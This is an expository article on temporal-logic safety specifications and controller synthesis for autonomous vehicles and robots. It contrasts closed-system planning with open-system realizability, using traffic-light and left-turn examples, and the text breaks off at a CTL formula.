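# Temporal-logic safety specifications for autonomous systems: the limits of modelling the environment as a closed system

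## Temporal-logic specifications and who makes each choice

A temporal-logic specification is a formula that describes how a system may and must behave over time. Engineers write these formulas for autonomous systems such as driverless cars, drones and mobile robots, where many requirements concern the order of events. For example, a car must never hit anything and must eventually arrive. Software can then check a finished design against the specification (verification) or construct a controller from it (synthesis). Synthesis produces either a rule for choosing actions that meets the specification or evidence that no such rule exists.

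Any guarantee obtained this way holds for a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) that it does not automatically carry over to the actual vehicle. Whether it does depends largely on how the model treats events that the controller does not decide. The simplest method treats the whole world as a closed system, in which the controller makes every open choice. On a public road, many outcomes depend instead on other drivers, pedestrians and the weather.

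### Transition systems

The basic model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which state can follow which under each action, one or more initial states, a set of atomic propositions, and a labelling that gives the propositions true in each state. An atomic proposition is a statement whose truth does not depend on the truth of any other, such as "the light is green". ("The light is green or red" is not atomic.) A single traffic light needs only two states and one action, which switches the light from red to green and back. A path is a sequence of states that starts at an initial state and follows the relation from each state to the next. This light has only one infinite path, in which red and green alternate forever.

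A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a faithful model would have infinitely many states. Methods for finite models therefore work on an abstraction, a finite transition system that stands in for the continuous dynamics. The state must also include the car's surroundings. In an example based on the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for driverless vehicles, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use the state (x, θ, v, Obs), where x is the position of the front bumper, θ is the heading, v is the speed, and Obs is the area that all other vehicles and obstacles occupy. The controller can affect the first three by steering and braking, but it has no comparable control over Obs.

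### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of infinite sequences of states. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and with four temporal operators:

- X p ("next"): p holds in the next state.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or in some later state.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and in every later state.
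- p U q ("until"): q holds now or in some later state, and p holds in every state before that one.

X and U are enough to define the rest, since F p abbreviates "true U p" and G p abbreviates "not F not p". Many authors write ◇ for F, □ for G and ○ for X. The model can represent a journey that ends as an infinite sequence by repeating the final state forever.

The Urban Challenge example yields three formulas:

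- G(no collision): the area the car covers never overlaps Obs.
- G(in a slow zone implies speed at or below the limit).
- F(checkpoint reached).

The whole specification is their conjunction. Operators can nest. GF p means p holds infinitely often, which suits a patrol robot that must keep returning to a place. G(p implies F q) means that whenever p holds, q holds then or later, as when a robot must go to its parking area whenever a signal to park arrives.

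"Until" is stronger in temporal logic than in everyday use, because p U q requires q to happen eventually. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues checked whether Alice, a driverless vehicle from the California Institute of Technology, could enter its disabled state only after a disable command. The formula "(not disabled) U command" would be wrong for this rule, since it would also require someone to send the command eventually. Their formula adds the alternative G(not disabled), which covers runs in which no command ever comes.

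### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a requirement whose every violation shows after finitely many steps. G(no collision) is a safety property because any run that violates it has a first moment of impact, and nothing the car does afterwards can undo the violation. The speed rule is a safety property for the same reason. A liveness property is a requirement that no finite run can violate. However long a car has driven without reaching its checkpoint, some continuation of the sequence still reaches it, so only a complete infinite run can violate F(checkpoint reached). This definition considers all possible continuations, including those a particular model rules out. In a particular model, the car may already have entered a one-way street from which no path leads back to the checkpoint. Failure is then certain, but the formula is still a liveness property.

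Adding a deadline to a liveness requirement makes it a safety requirement. "Reach the checkpoint within two steps", written c ∨ Xc ∨ XXc with c for the checkpoint, is permanently violated once two steps pass without an arrival. Some formulas, such as p U q, combine both kinds of requirement. The liveness part is that q must eventually occur, and the safety part is that p must hold as long as q has not occurred. The Alice formula includes only the safety part.

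Neither kind is of much use alone. A car that never leaves its garage may well satisfy every safety rule in the example, and F(checkpoint reached) by itself permits collisions on the way.

### What a branching arrow can mean

A transition system is nondeterministic where more than one state can come next. The word covers several different situations. To illustrate them, suppose a diagram has three states, Approach, Clear and Crash. In Approach, a car nears a junction while a van comes along the crossing road. One arrow leads from Approach to Clear, in which both vehicles have passed safely, and another leads to Crash. Clear and Crash each have an arrow back to themselves.

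The two arrows out of Approach may represent choices the car can make: brake and end in Clear, or accelerate and end in Crash. In that case, the controller chooses the arrow, and it can satisfy G(not Crash) by always braking in Approach.

They could just as well represent the van driver's choice of whether to give way. The drawing would be the same, but the car's controller could no longer rule out Crash.

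Some branches in the model don't represent anyone's choice. Suppose the car brakes in either case, and the outcome depends on whether the road is icy. The road is already either icy or not, but the modeller doesn't know which and has drawn an arrow for each possibility. Better information would remove one of these arrows, which is not true of the arrows for the van driver's choice.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use nondeterminism in all these ways. They describe a controller as restricting the nondeterministic choices of a transition system. They also use nondeterminism for environment behaviour outside the system's control, and for vehicles whose motion the designer does not know exactly.

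Labelling the arrows with actions only partly settles who makes each choice. If two arrows from one state carry the same action, a controller that picks actions cannot choose between them, so something else does. A model is action-deterministic if the state and action together always determine the next state. Even in such a model, the controller may not be able to choose every action. For example, a model of two traffic lights at a crossing can have one action that switches the first light and another that switches the second, each with a single outcome. A controller wired to only one of the lights cannot choose when the other changes.

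The modeller therefore has to record separately who makes each choice. One way is to use an input-output transition system, which divides the atomic propositions into inputs, set by the environment, and outputs, set by the system. At each step, the current state and the inputs determine the outputs and the next state.

### Closed and open systems

Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001), in *Module checking*, define a closed system as one whose state completely determines its behaviour, and an open system as one whose behaviour depends on its interaction with its environment. A closed system may still contain nondeterminism. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited*, explain that all such choices in a closed system are internal, meaning the system resolves them, whereas an open system also has external choices, which the environment resolves. Their example in *Robust Satisfaction* is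 a cash machine that reads whether the customer wants to deposit or withdraw, so the customer decides which state follows. In control problems, the environment is everything that affects the state and that the controller does not choose. An exogenous input is a value or move that enters the model from the environment.

For verification in LTL, it makes no difference whether the system or its environment makes each choice. A finished design satisfies an LTL formula only if all its paths do, so a checker has to examine every branch either way. Kupferman and Vardi justify this with a "maximal environment", which leaves every external choice available. The design and that environment form a closed system that already contains all the behaviour any other environment could produce. The distinction matters for branching-time logics, which can also express that some path exists. For example, the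 cash machine's diagram shows that it can always eventually take in money, but this is false if every customer in the queue only withdraws.

The distinction also matters for LTL in synthesis, because a controller works by excluding paths and can exclude only those that depend on its own choices.

In general, a controller is a strategy, a rule that gives the next action for each history of observed states. Some strategies need only the current state, such as going on green and stopping on red at a junction with signals. But Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that a car at a junction with stop signs has to remember how many cars arrived before it.

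Two properties of a specification then need separate names. It is satisfiable if some sequence of states meets it. It is realizable if some strategy meets it whatever the environment does. For a model M and a specification φ, with π ⊨ φ meaning that path π satisfies φ, synthesis asks:

- in a closed system, whether a good path exists: ∃π ∈ Paths(M) such that π ⊨ φ;
- in an open system, whether a strategy exists such that every path it allows is good: ∃σ ∀π ∈ Paths(M, σ), π ⊨ φ.

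Paths(M, σ) contains every path that can arise when the controller follows strategy σ and the environment makes any move the model permits. If the controller determines every move, each strategy produces exactly one path, so the two questions have the same answer. It is then enough to search for a single path, which standard automaton-based tools can do.

Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues, in *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, express the contrast in terms of signals, with an existential quantifier over the outputs and a universal quantifier over the inputs. The order of the quantifiers also matters. The controller has to act before it has seen the rest of the inputs, so it is not enough that some good sequence of outputs exists for every sequence of inputs. Suppose a car must pull now into whichever lane the van will leave free a moment later. The car has a correct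 move for each thing the van might do, but it has no strategy that works in every case because it must choose a lane before the van does.

Every realizable specification is satisfiable, so a specification that no path can meet is also unrealizable. Ordinary traffic rules can produce such a specification. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two official Singapore driving handbooks. One suggests leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked in a narrow lane with such a line, no path past it follows both rules. The map can also make a specification unsatisfiable. Wiltsche (2018), in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, observes that a robot can visit every location repeatedly only if the map is strongly connected, meaning that a route leads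 from each location to every other.

The literature does not use "realizability" uniformly. In their introduction to LTL, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define it as the existence of a transition system that satisfies the formula. They don't mention inputs, and without inputs this condition amounts to satisfiability. For open systems, they also require the controller to succeed against all possible environment behaviour.

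### From Church's problem to realizability

The open version of the question is older than temporal logic. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked how to construct a circuit from a logical specification that relates an endless stream of inputs to an endless stream of outputs. The circuit must produce its outputs as the inputs arrive, and they must satisfy the specification for every possible input stream. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* illustrates the problem with an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. It must never grant both clients access at once, and it must eventually grant each request. A simple solution ignores the requests and grants access to each client in turn, so the specification is realizable even though the environment is free to do anything.

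Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between system and environment, and Michael Rabin gave another solution based on automata that read infinite trees. Both solutions showed that an algorithm exists, but neither was practical because the logic they used for specifications leads to extreme running times.

Amir Pnueli introduced LTL as a specification language for programs in 1977. It revived interest in synthesis during the 1980s because its formulas take much less computation to translate into automata than those of the logic used before. In 1985, Harel and Pnueli distinguished closed systems from open ones and called the open ones "reactive", which is where the term "reactive synthesis" comes from.

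The first attempts at synthesis from temporal logic treated the system as closed. Pnueli's 2006 lecture on the history of the subject, *Synthesis of Designs*, recalls that around 1981 Pierre Wolper, working with linear logic, and Allen Emerson, working with branching logic, both concluded that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable, and that a program can be extracted from any model that satisfies it. This is correct for a system without outside inputs. Vardi, in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, explains that it fails for an open system because the satisfying model handles only one sequence of inputs, while the program has to handle all of them. He credits the stricter criterion, the existence of a winning strategy, to two 1989 works, one by Abadi, Lamport and Wolper and the other by Pnueli and Rosner.

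## Synthesising a controller for a closed system

Synthesising a controller for a closed system means finding one path that satisfies the specification. This is hard because paths are infinite, and even a small transition system can have infinitely many. The standard method turns the specification into a finite automaton and then searches a finite graph. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe this method for a finite, action-deterministic transition system whose state the controller can always observe.

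### Translating the formula into an automaton

A Büchi automaton reads an infinite sequence and either accepts or rejects it. It has a finite set of states Q, a set of initial states Q₀, a transition relation δ and a set of accepting states F. At each step it reads one letter, which here is the set of atomic propositions true at that moment, and moves to a state that δ allows for that letter. A run is the resulting infinite sequence of states. A run is accepting if it visits F infinitely often, and the automaton accepts a sequence if at least one run on it is accepting. Software can translate any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the formula.

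The Urban Challenge specification (no collision, no speeding in slow zones, eventually reach the checkpoint) needs only two automaton states, "not yet there" and "been there". The automaton starts in the first, moves to the second when the car reaches the checkpoint, and stays there. Only "been there" is accepting, so a car that never arrives violates the liveness requirement and produces no accepting run. To enforce the safety rules, neither state has a transition for a letter that includes a collision or speeding, so a run that meets such a letter stops and cannot be accepting.

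Some formulas are translated into nondeterministic automata. One example is FGp, where p means "the robot is parked", which requires the robot to park eventually and stay parked. Its automaton waits in a non-accepting state and at some point jumps to an accepting state, from which it can continue only while p holds. The sequence so far doesn't determine when to jump, but the automaton accepts if some choice works. This is not a problem in a closed system, because the search selects the jump together with the rest of the path. General methods for open systems first make the automaton deterministic, which can make it exponentially larger.

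### Two traffic lights

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues illustrate the method with two traffic lights, each either red or green. Let GR mean that light 1 is green and light 2 is red. The transition system then has four states, RR, GR, RG and GG, and starts in RR. One action switches light 1 and another switches light 2. The specification is that the lights are never both green and that each turns green again and again:

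G(not g₁ or not g₂) ∧ GF g₁ ∧ GF g₂

Here g₁ and g₂ stand for "light 1 is green" and "light 2 is green". An automaton with three states is enough:

- A (initial): waiting for light 1 to be green. It moves to B when that happens and otherwise stays in A.
- B: waiting for light 2 to be green. It moves to C when that happens and otherwise stays in B.
- C (accepting): both lights have had their turn. It moves to B if light 1 is green at the next step and otherwise to A.

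No state has a transition for a letter in which both lights are green. A run visits C infinitely often exactly when each light is green infinitely often.

The next step combines the automaton with the transition system. Their product is a graph whose states are pairs (s, q), with s a state of the transition system and q a state of the automaton. An action leads from (s, q) to (t, r) if it leads from s to t in the transition system and the automaton can move from q to r on reading the propositions true in t. Each pair therefore records both the condition of the lights and the progress made on the specification. Of the twelve possible pairs, the system can reach only five:

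| Product state | Switch light 1 | Switch light 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (RR, A) | (GR, B) | (RG, A) |
| (GR, B) | (RR, B) | blocked |
| (RR, B) | (GR, B) | (RG, C) |
| (RG, C) | blocked | (RR, A) |
| (RG, A) | blocked | (RR, A) |

The blocked moves would turn both lights green.

The algorithm now searches for a product state that is reachable from the start, lies on a cycle, and has an accepting automaton state. Searching for cycles is enough because, in a finite product, a path that visits accepting states infinitely often must visit at least one of them twice, and the system can repeat the stretch between those visits forever. So if any such path exists, there is one with a finite opening stretch followed by a repeated cycle.

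In the example, (RG, C) meets all three conditions. It lies on the cycle (RR, A), (GR, B), (RR, B), (RG, C), which returns to (RR, A). Dropping the automaton states leaves the plan RR, GR, RR, RG, repeated forever. The controller carries out this plan by switching light 1 twice, then light 2 twice, and repeating.

The plan has a different action for each of its two visits to RR. A controller that chose actions based only on the lights would always do the same thing there, and one of the lights would never turn green. The automaton state provides the missing memory because it is A at one visit and B at the other.

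The search can also show that no controller exists. Suppose the designer adds the rule that at least one light is always green. No path meets this rule, since both lights start red. Starting in GR would not help, because each action switches one light, leading to RR or GG. With the added rule, the product contains no reachable accepting cycle, which proves that no controller for this model can meet the specification.

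### Using a counterexample as the plan

Model checkers, programs that verify finished designs, already perform this search. To check whether every path of a model satisfies a property ψ, a model checker builds a Büchi automaton for "not ψ", forms its product with the model and searches for a reachable accepting cycle. If it finds one, it returns the corresponding path, which violates ψ, as a counterexample.

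To obtain a plan for a specification φ, the designer sets ψ to "not φ" and asks the model checker to prove that every path violates φ. If the claim is false, the counterexample is a path that satisfies φ, and the controller can use it as its plan. If the claim is true, no plan exists. The checker negates ψ, which gives φ, so it builds the automaton for φ and carries out the search described above. For the traffic lights, the sequence RR, GR, RR, RG, repeated forever, is a counterexample to the claim that no sequence of switches meets the specification.

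This lets designers use mature tools such as Spin and NuSMV without writing a synthesis program.

### What the search costs

The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, so the product has up to |S| · 2^O(|φ|) states, where |S| is the number of states in the transition system and |φ| is the number of operators in the formula. A nested depth-first search finds an accepting cycle in time linear in the number of states and transitions of the product. The outer search looks for accepting states, and the inner search checks whether each one lies on a cycle.

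This scaling often suits robot planning, where the formula tends to be short and the map large. For a fixed formula, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the map's graph.

The transition system itself can still be enormous. A model with n variables, each with P possible values, can have Pⁿ states, so thirty two-colour lights give more than a billion. Model checkers cope with this in several ways. Spin constructs the product as it searches, so it may find a plan before building most of the graph. NuSMV represents large sets of states in compressed form.

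### The step that needs a closed system

The automaton, the product and the cycle are the same whether the controller or another driver chooses the transitions. Using the path as a controller is the first step that assumes a closed system.

Let the path be s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. For each step i, the method picks an action αᵢ that leads from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues then define the controller u by two cases:

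- u(history) = αᵢ, if the history is exactly s₀, s₁, …, sᵢ;
- u(history) = any available action, otherwise.

They remark that this construction works because a closed system has "full control over the non-deterministic choices" and no exogenous inputs. The controller "simply picks the next state". This requires that αᵢ can lead only to sᵢ₊₁ and that nothing outside the controller can change the state. The history then always matches the plan, so the second case never arises and the definition can leave the action for that case arbitrary.

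If a gust of wind or another driver pushes the system off the path even once, the second case applies from then on. Returning to the planned route does not help, because the history still contains the deviation. The controller may then take any action, including one that causes a crash. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also apply the method to a left turn across oncoming traffic, but only by assuming that the oncoming vehicle's motion and the light's changes are fully determined.

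Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) call the deterministic case a planning problem in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. A fixed list of inputs is enough because the controller can work out every future state in advance, without observing any of them. Control engineers call such a list an "open-loop" plan, while a "closed-loop" controller adjusts its actions to what it observes. These terms are easy to confuse with open and closed systems. A closed system needs only an open-loop plan, while an open system generally needs a closed-loop controller.

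### Better plans and conflicting rules

Because the problem is a graph search, the designer can also optimise the plan. If each transition has a weight, such as its duration or length, a shortest-path algorithm can find the lowest-weight route that satisfies the specification.

The same idea helps when no path obeys every rule. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call this minimum-violation synthesis. The designer ranks the rules in levels, and the planner looks for a finite path to a goal state that breaks the important rules as little as possible. Their example for a car has three levels:

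1. avoid collisions;
2. stay on the road;
3. keep clear of other vehicles and stay in the correct lane.

Each path π then has the cost

J(π) = (λ₀(π), λ₁(π), λ₂(π), W(π)),

where λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ measure the violations at the three levels, from the most important to the least, and W is the total time or distance. The planner compares these lists lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. It looks at the first entries and moves on to the next only if they are equal. No saving at a lower level can therefore justify even a slightly worse violation at a higher one.

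Consider the badly parked vehicle beside a double white line, which a car cannot pass without breaking a rule. Suppose the car has three ways past, with violations and journey time in seconds:

- squeeze past inside the lane: (0, 0, 4, 30);
- cross the double line: (0, 0, 6, 31);
- drive over the verge: (0, 1, 1, 29).

The verge is the quickest route and breaks the third-level rules least, but the car does not take it because it is the only route that leaves the road. Squeezing past is better than crossing the line because its third-level violations total 4 rather than 6. Rules at the same level can also have weights. If each second of insufficient clearance counts double, the total for squeezing past rises to 8 and the car crosses the line instead.

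The result depends on how the designer measures violation. Some measures count the states that the planner would have to delete from a path to satisfy the rule. Others score the margin by which a path satisfies each rule, but Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn that this can distort the ranking. Such a score would reward a car for leaving the road to get further away from other vehicles, even when there was no danger of a collision.

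They also show that many traffic rules need no automaton. These rules have the form G(P), where P concerns only the current and next states, and repeating a state does not change whether the path satisfies them. Every violation occurs in a single state or on a single transition, so the planner can assign each transition its own penalty. The penalty is the time spent in the state if the transition leaves an unsafe one, or one unit if the transition itself breaks the rule. A path's total penalty is the sum of these, so the planner can search the original graph instead of its larger product with an automaton. The computational complexity is then the same as for ordinary route-finding algorithms such as Dijkstra's and A*. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, all the rules enforced in the 2007 Urban Challenge can take this form.

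Under this definition, the planner considers only paths that end in a goal state, so reaching the goal effectively takes priority over every rule, including the one against collisions. If every route to the goal involves a collision, the planner still returns the route with the least collision time. A designer who would rather have the car stop must include suitable stopping places among the goal states.

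### Early robot planners and suitable settings

In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) divided a robot's surroundings into regions, used model checkers to generate a sequence of regions that satisfies a temporal-logic formula, and used continuous controllers to drive the robot through that sequence. They aimed to guarantee that the continuous motion satisfies the formula whenever the discrete plan does.

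In *A Fully Automated Framework for Control of Linear Systems from LTL Specifications*, Kloetzer and Belta treated systems with linear continuous dynamics. They partitioned the state space according to the linear conditions in the formula and built a transition system on the resulting pieces. Their logic omits the "next" operator, which has no obvious meaning for continuous motion.

In both cases, low-level control has to make the abstraction reliable. "Go to the next room" can have a single outcome in the model only if a continuous controller brings the robot to the next room every time. Fainekos, Girard and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, showed how to do this for a robot that cannot change its velocity instantly. Their planner uses a simpler model in which velocity can change instantly, and a tracking controller keeps the real robot within a distance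 δ of the planned motion. To allow for this error, they replace the formula with a stricter one, chosen so that any motion within δ of a path satisfying the stricter formula satisfies the original. The bound δ is proportional to the top speed allowed in the simpler model, so slower plans permit closer tracking.

The example task is to visit regions 2, 3 and 4 in that order, then return to region 1 while avoiding regions 2 and 3, and stay there. The map is fixed, no other agent moves on it, and the equations of motion contain no disturbance. The tracking error comes entirely from the robot's inertia, so the model remains closed.

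Another paper by Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) allows an adversary to instantly move the robot to another place a finite number of times. Its guarantee still holds because, after the last such move, only the controller determines where the robot goes. A guarantee is harder to achieve when the environment can interfere forever.

A closed model is adequate where the designer can establish that each command has a predictable result and that nothing else moves unpredictably. A robot in a fenced workspace with fixed obstacles can meet both conditions. So can a robot working near a conveyor on a fixed timetable, because the model can include the conveyor in its state and use the clock to determine its next position. If one central controller commands all the robots in a warehouse that people cannot enter, the controller determines all their moves. Planning for the whole fleet is then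 still a search for one path, although the number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots.

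## Where the closed-system assumption fails and where it is harmless

On a road, unlike in a fenced workspace, a fixed plan can end in a collision if another driver pauses unexpectedly just once. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, which is simple enough to count exactly the cases in which this happens.

### A left turn in numbers

The road consists of numbered cells. The turning car passes through c7, c8, c4 and c9 in that order, and the oncoming car drives from c0 through c1, c2 and so on to c6. Their routes share only c4. At each step, the turning car either stays in its cell or moves to the next one. The specification for the closed version of the example is

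not (both cars in c4) U (turning car in c9).

The turning car must therefore reach c9, and the two cars must not share c4 before it does. (The original model also has a traffic light, which the following calculation leaves out.)

Suppose the turning car starts in c7 and the oncoming car in c2, and in the model the oncoming car advances one cell at every step. If the turning car doesn't wait, both cars are in c4 at step 2. The shortest safe plans have it wait one step, in either c7 or c8. If it waits in c8, its plan is c7, c8, c8, c4, c9, and it enters c4 at step 3, when the oncoming car is in c5.

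This plan is correct for the model. Now suppose the oncoming car may pause at any step, as in Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' open-system version of the example. Over three steps it has 2³ = 8 possible behaviours. If the turning car keeps to its plan, it is in c4 only at step 3, and the oncoming car is there then too if it has advanced twice and paused once. The pause can come at any of the three steps, so 3 of the 8 behaviours end in a collision.

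The plan that the closed model rejects collides in fewer behaviours. A turning car that drives straight through enters c4 at step 2 and meets the oncoming car only if that car advances at both of the first two steps. This happens in 2 of the 8 behaviours. These counts are not probabilities, which would depend on how often drivers pause. But a guarantee against every behaviour fails if even one leads to a collision.

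A longer wait doesn't solve the problem. If a fixed plan enters c4 at step k, the oncoming car is there in k(k − 1)/2 of its 2ᵏ possible behaviours. For k = 10 this is 45 out of 1,024, and the fraction never falls to zero. Any fixed plan that takes the turning car into c4 can therefore cause a collision. To enter c4 safely, the turning car has to observe where the oncoming car is.

### Replanning at every step

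The usual reply is that a sensible car would observe both positions after each step, compute a new plan from there and carry out only the first move, instead of following one plan to the end. Control engineers call this receding-horizon control.

Suppose the planner does this but keeps the closed model, in which the oncoming car always advances. Suppose also that both cars move simultaneously, so the turning car has to choose before it sees what the other does. It starts by moving to c8. What happens next depends on the oncoming car:

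- If the oncoming car pauses in c2, the planner sends the turning car across in front of it. The turning car enters c4 while the other is still in c2 or c3, and leaves for c9 at the following step. This is safe whatever the oncoming car does.
- If the oncoming car advances to c3, the planner expects it in c4 next and waits. If the oncoming car then pauses in c3, the planner makes the same prediction again and continues to wait.
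- If the oncoming car has reached c4, the planner expects it to leave and sends the turning car in. If the oncoming car pauses there, the two collide.

The table lists all eight behaviours, with the cells that each car occupies at steps 1, 2 and 3.

| Oncoming car's moves | Oncoming car | Fixed plan: c8, c8, c4 | Turning car with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| advance, advance, advance | c3, c4, c5 | safe | c8, c8, c4: safe |
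| advance, advance, pause | c3, c4, c4 | collision | c8, c8, c4: collision |
| advance, pause, advance | c3, c3, c4 | collision | c8, c8, c8: safe |
| advance, pause, pause | c3, c3, c3 | safe | c8, c8, c8: safe |
| pause, advance, advance | c2, c3, c4 | collision | c8, c4, c9: safe |
| pause, advance, pause | c2, c3, c3 | safe | c8, c4, c9: safe |
| pause, pause, advance | c2, c2, c3 | safe | c8, c4, c9: safe |
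| pause, pause, pause | c2, c2, c2 | safe | c8, c4, c9: safe |

Replanning reduces the collisions within three steps from 3 of 8 behaviours to 1 of 8. Some of the other behaviours can still end in a collision, because the turning car is waiting in c8 and will enter c4 as soon as it detects the other car there. Collisions have occurred in 3 of 16 behaviours after four steps and 7 of 32 after five, and the proportion approaches one quarter as the number of steps grows.

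If the closed model predicts that the oncoming car will stand still instead of advancing, the danger moves from c4 to c3. The planner correctly stays out while the car is in c4, but it enters when the car is in c3, and the two collide if the car then advances. This happens in 2 of the 8 behaviours.

A safe rule has to allow for both moves, so it lets the turning car enter c4 only if the oncoming car is in neither c3 nor c4. With this rule, no behaviour leads to a collision. The rule does not guarantee that the turning car ever completes the turn, since the oncoming car might stop in c4 for good, but that is a separate liveness problem.

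The order of moves matters too. In the open version by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the environment moves first at each step and the controller sees that move before choosing its own. Replanning with the closed model is then safe in this example, because a car in c8 can see that the oncoming car has stayed in c4 and can stay out. They suggest waiting until the oncoming car has reached c5 or c6. This order of moves assumes that the car can detect a movement and respond to it within one time step, and whether that is realistic depends on the vehicle.

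### When replanning is enough

Even a car that sees every move first can, if it relies on replanning, reach a state where no plan guarantees safety. The left turn avoids this problem because the car can always wait in c8 and can always leave c4 at the next step. But suppose a car that cannot reverse is approaching a single-lane bridge. A van is standing at the far end, and the planner models it as staying there. The car drives onto the bridge, and the van then enters from the other end. The car notices at once, but no plan now guarantees that they won't collide, because stopping does not prevent the van from driving into it.

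Replanning is enough to maintain a safety property if the first move of each new plan meets two conditions. The move must be safe against everything the environment can do at that step, and it must lead, whatever the environment does, to a state in which the planner will again find such a move. A delivery robot in a hospital can often meet both conditions. If a trolley blocks its corridor, it can stop safely and look for another route, provided it drives slowly enough to stop in time and standing still is always safe. It can then use a closed model to choose its route, because its safety doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

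Reaching a goal requires more, because each interruption may undo some of the robot's progress. Replanning still works if the interruptions eventually stop, none of them violates a safety rule, and the goal remains reachable after the last one. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas rely on this when they let an adversary displace their robot only finitely many times.

Checking these conditions requires an open model, since they concern every move the environment can make. Receding-horizon methods can also use an open model from the start. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues do this for systems with a suitable structure. To reduce computation, they divide a large reactive synthesis problem into smaller ones with shorter horizons and solve each as the system reaches it.

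### Satisfiable but unrealizable

In the left turn, the closed plan depends on a move that the oncoming car has not yet made. A very short formula isolates this difficulty:

G(y iff X x)

At each step, the environment sets x and the controller sets y. The formula requires y to be true now exactly when x will be true at the next step. For example, y could be a warning lamp that must be lit exactly when a pedestrian will be on the crossing one step later.

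The formula is satisfiable, because it holds if x and y are both true forever. But it is unrealizable, because whatever value the controller gives y, the environment can violate the formula by giving x the opposite value at the next step. Seeing the current value of x and remembering all earlier values does not help the controller, because they do not restrict the next one.

No strategy can do better than guessing. At each step, its choices and the inputs so far determine the one value of x that would comply, so only one of the 2ⁿ possible sequences for the next n values complies throughout, or 1 in 1,024 over ten steps. Closed-system synthesis could still return the plan "keep the lamp lit", which is correct only if a pedestrian is always on the crossing.

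The formula itself contains no information about who sets which proposition, and the answer changes with that:

| Who sets x | Who sets y | Can the controller guarantee G(y iff X x)? |
|---|---|---|
| controller | controller | yes, by keeping both true |
| controller | environment | yes, by copying the previous value of y into x |
| environment | controller | no |
| environment | environment | no |

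Only the top row describes a closed system. All four rows have the same satisfying sequences, so a satisfiability test cannot distinguish them.

Replacing "iff" with "implies" weakens the requirement. Let y mean "enter the cell" and x mean "the cell is free". G(y implies X x) is realizable, because a controller that never enters satisfies it. Adding F y, which requires the car to enter eventually, makes the specification unrealizable again if the environment can block the cell at any step. A controller can avoid depending on a prediction as long as the specification allows it to do nothing.

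A controller that knew the whole future could satisfy G(y iff X x), since it would only have to copy each value of x one step early. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example in which even perfect foresight would not help. They simplified it from a hardware specification that had been particularly difficult to analyse. The environment controls the signals "request" and "cancel", and the system controls "grant". There are two requirements:

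- G(request implies X F grant): a grant follows every request, at the next step or later.
- G((cancel or grant) implies X not grant): after a cancel or a grant, there is no grant at the next step.

If the environment sends a request and sends "cancel" at that step and every step after it, the second requirement rules out every later grant, so the first requirement fails. The specification is still satisfiable, for example by a sequence with no cancels.

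The two kinds of failure need different repairs. If the controller lacks foresight, giving it information earlier or letting it respond later may be enough. For example, the lamp specification becomes realizable if the lamp may show where the pedestrian was one step ago. The designer has to weaken the requirement or restrict what the environment may do when the environment can block every correct response.

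### Checking a finished controller

Treating the model as closed does no harm when we verify a finished controller against an LTL formula, provided the model contains every move the environment can make.

The left turn illustrates this condition. If the oncoming car always advances in the model, a model checker confirms that the fixed plan is safe. If the car can also pause, the checker returns a counterexample such as "advance, advance, pause". Verifying the plan with the same closed model that produced it cannot reveal the error, because no path in that model contains a pause.

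Including too many environment moves is less dangerous than including too few. If a formula holds on all paths of a model, it also holds on any subset of them. A proof that allows the oncoming car to reverse is still valid if the car never does, though the extra behaviour may cause a false alarm. Kupferman and Vardi show that the same reasoning applies to branching-time formulas that only make claims about all paths and never claim that some path exists.

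Designers can therefore let a planner propose a controller from a closed model, provided a model checker then tests it in an open one. If the controller passes, the guarantee is as good as one from any other method. If it fails, another controller might still pass. In the left turn, every fixed plan that enters c4 fails, although there is a safe rule based on the oncoming car's position.

Missing inputs can matter in real software. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how Spin exposed a fault in an early version of the software for the driverless vehicle Alice. One module passed commands to the brakes, throttle and gears. It received driving instructions from a path-following module and emergency commands (pause, run or disable) from the competition organisers. The Spin model had a component for each module and one for the organisers, who were part of the environment. One requirement was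 that a pause command must eventually put the software in its paused state, unless the vehicle was already disabled.

Spin returned a counterexample in which the software did not change state as required after an emergency command. The software sampled the latest command only at the start of each cycle. If the organisers sent "pause" mid-cycle and "run" immediately afterwards, the software never processed the pause and the vehicle did not stop. A model in which the organisers sent at most one command per cycle would have hidden this fault.

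The team added assumptions to the model, including that the module runs at least once for each emergency command, and Spin then verified the requirements. The existing software did not satisfy these assumptions, so the team changed it to queue the commands and process them one by one.

### When a property says that something stays possible

Ordinary model checking can give the wrong answer for an open system if the specification says that some future is possible. "A reset always stays possible" is such a requirement. LTL cannot express it, because LTL formulas describe one path at a time. CTL, a branching-time logic, can. It puts one of two path quantifiers directly before each temporal operator: A for "on every path" and E for "on some path". The requirement is then

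AG EF reset.

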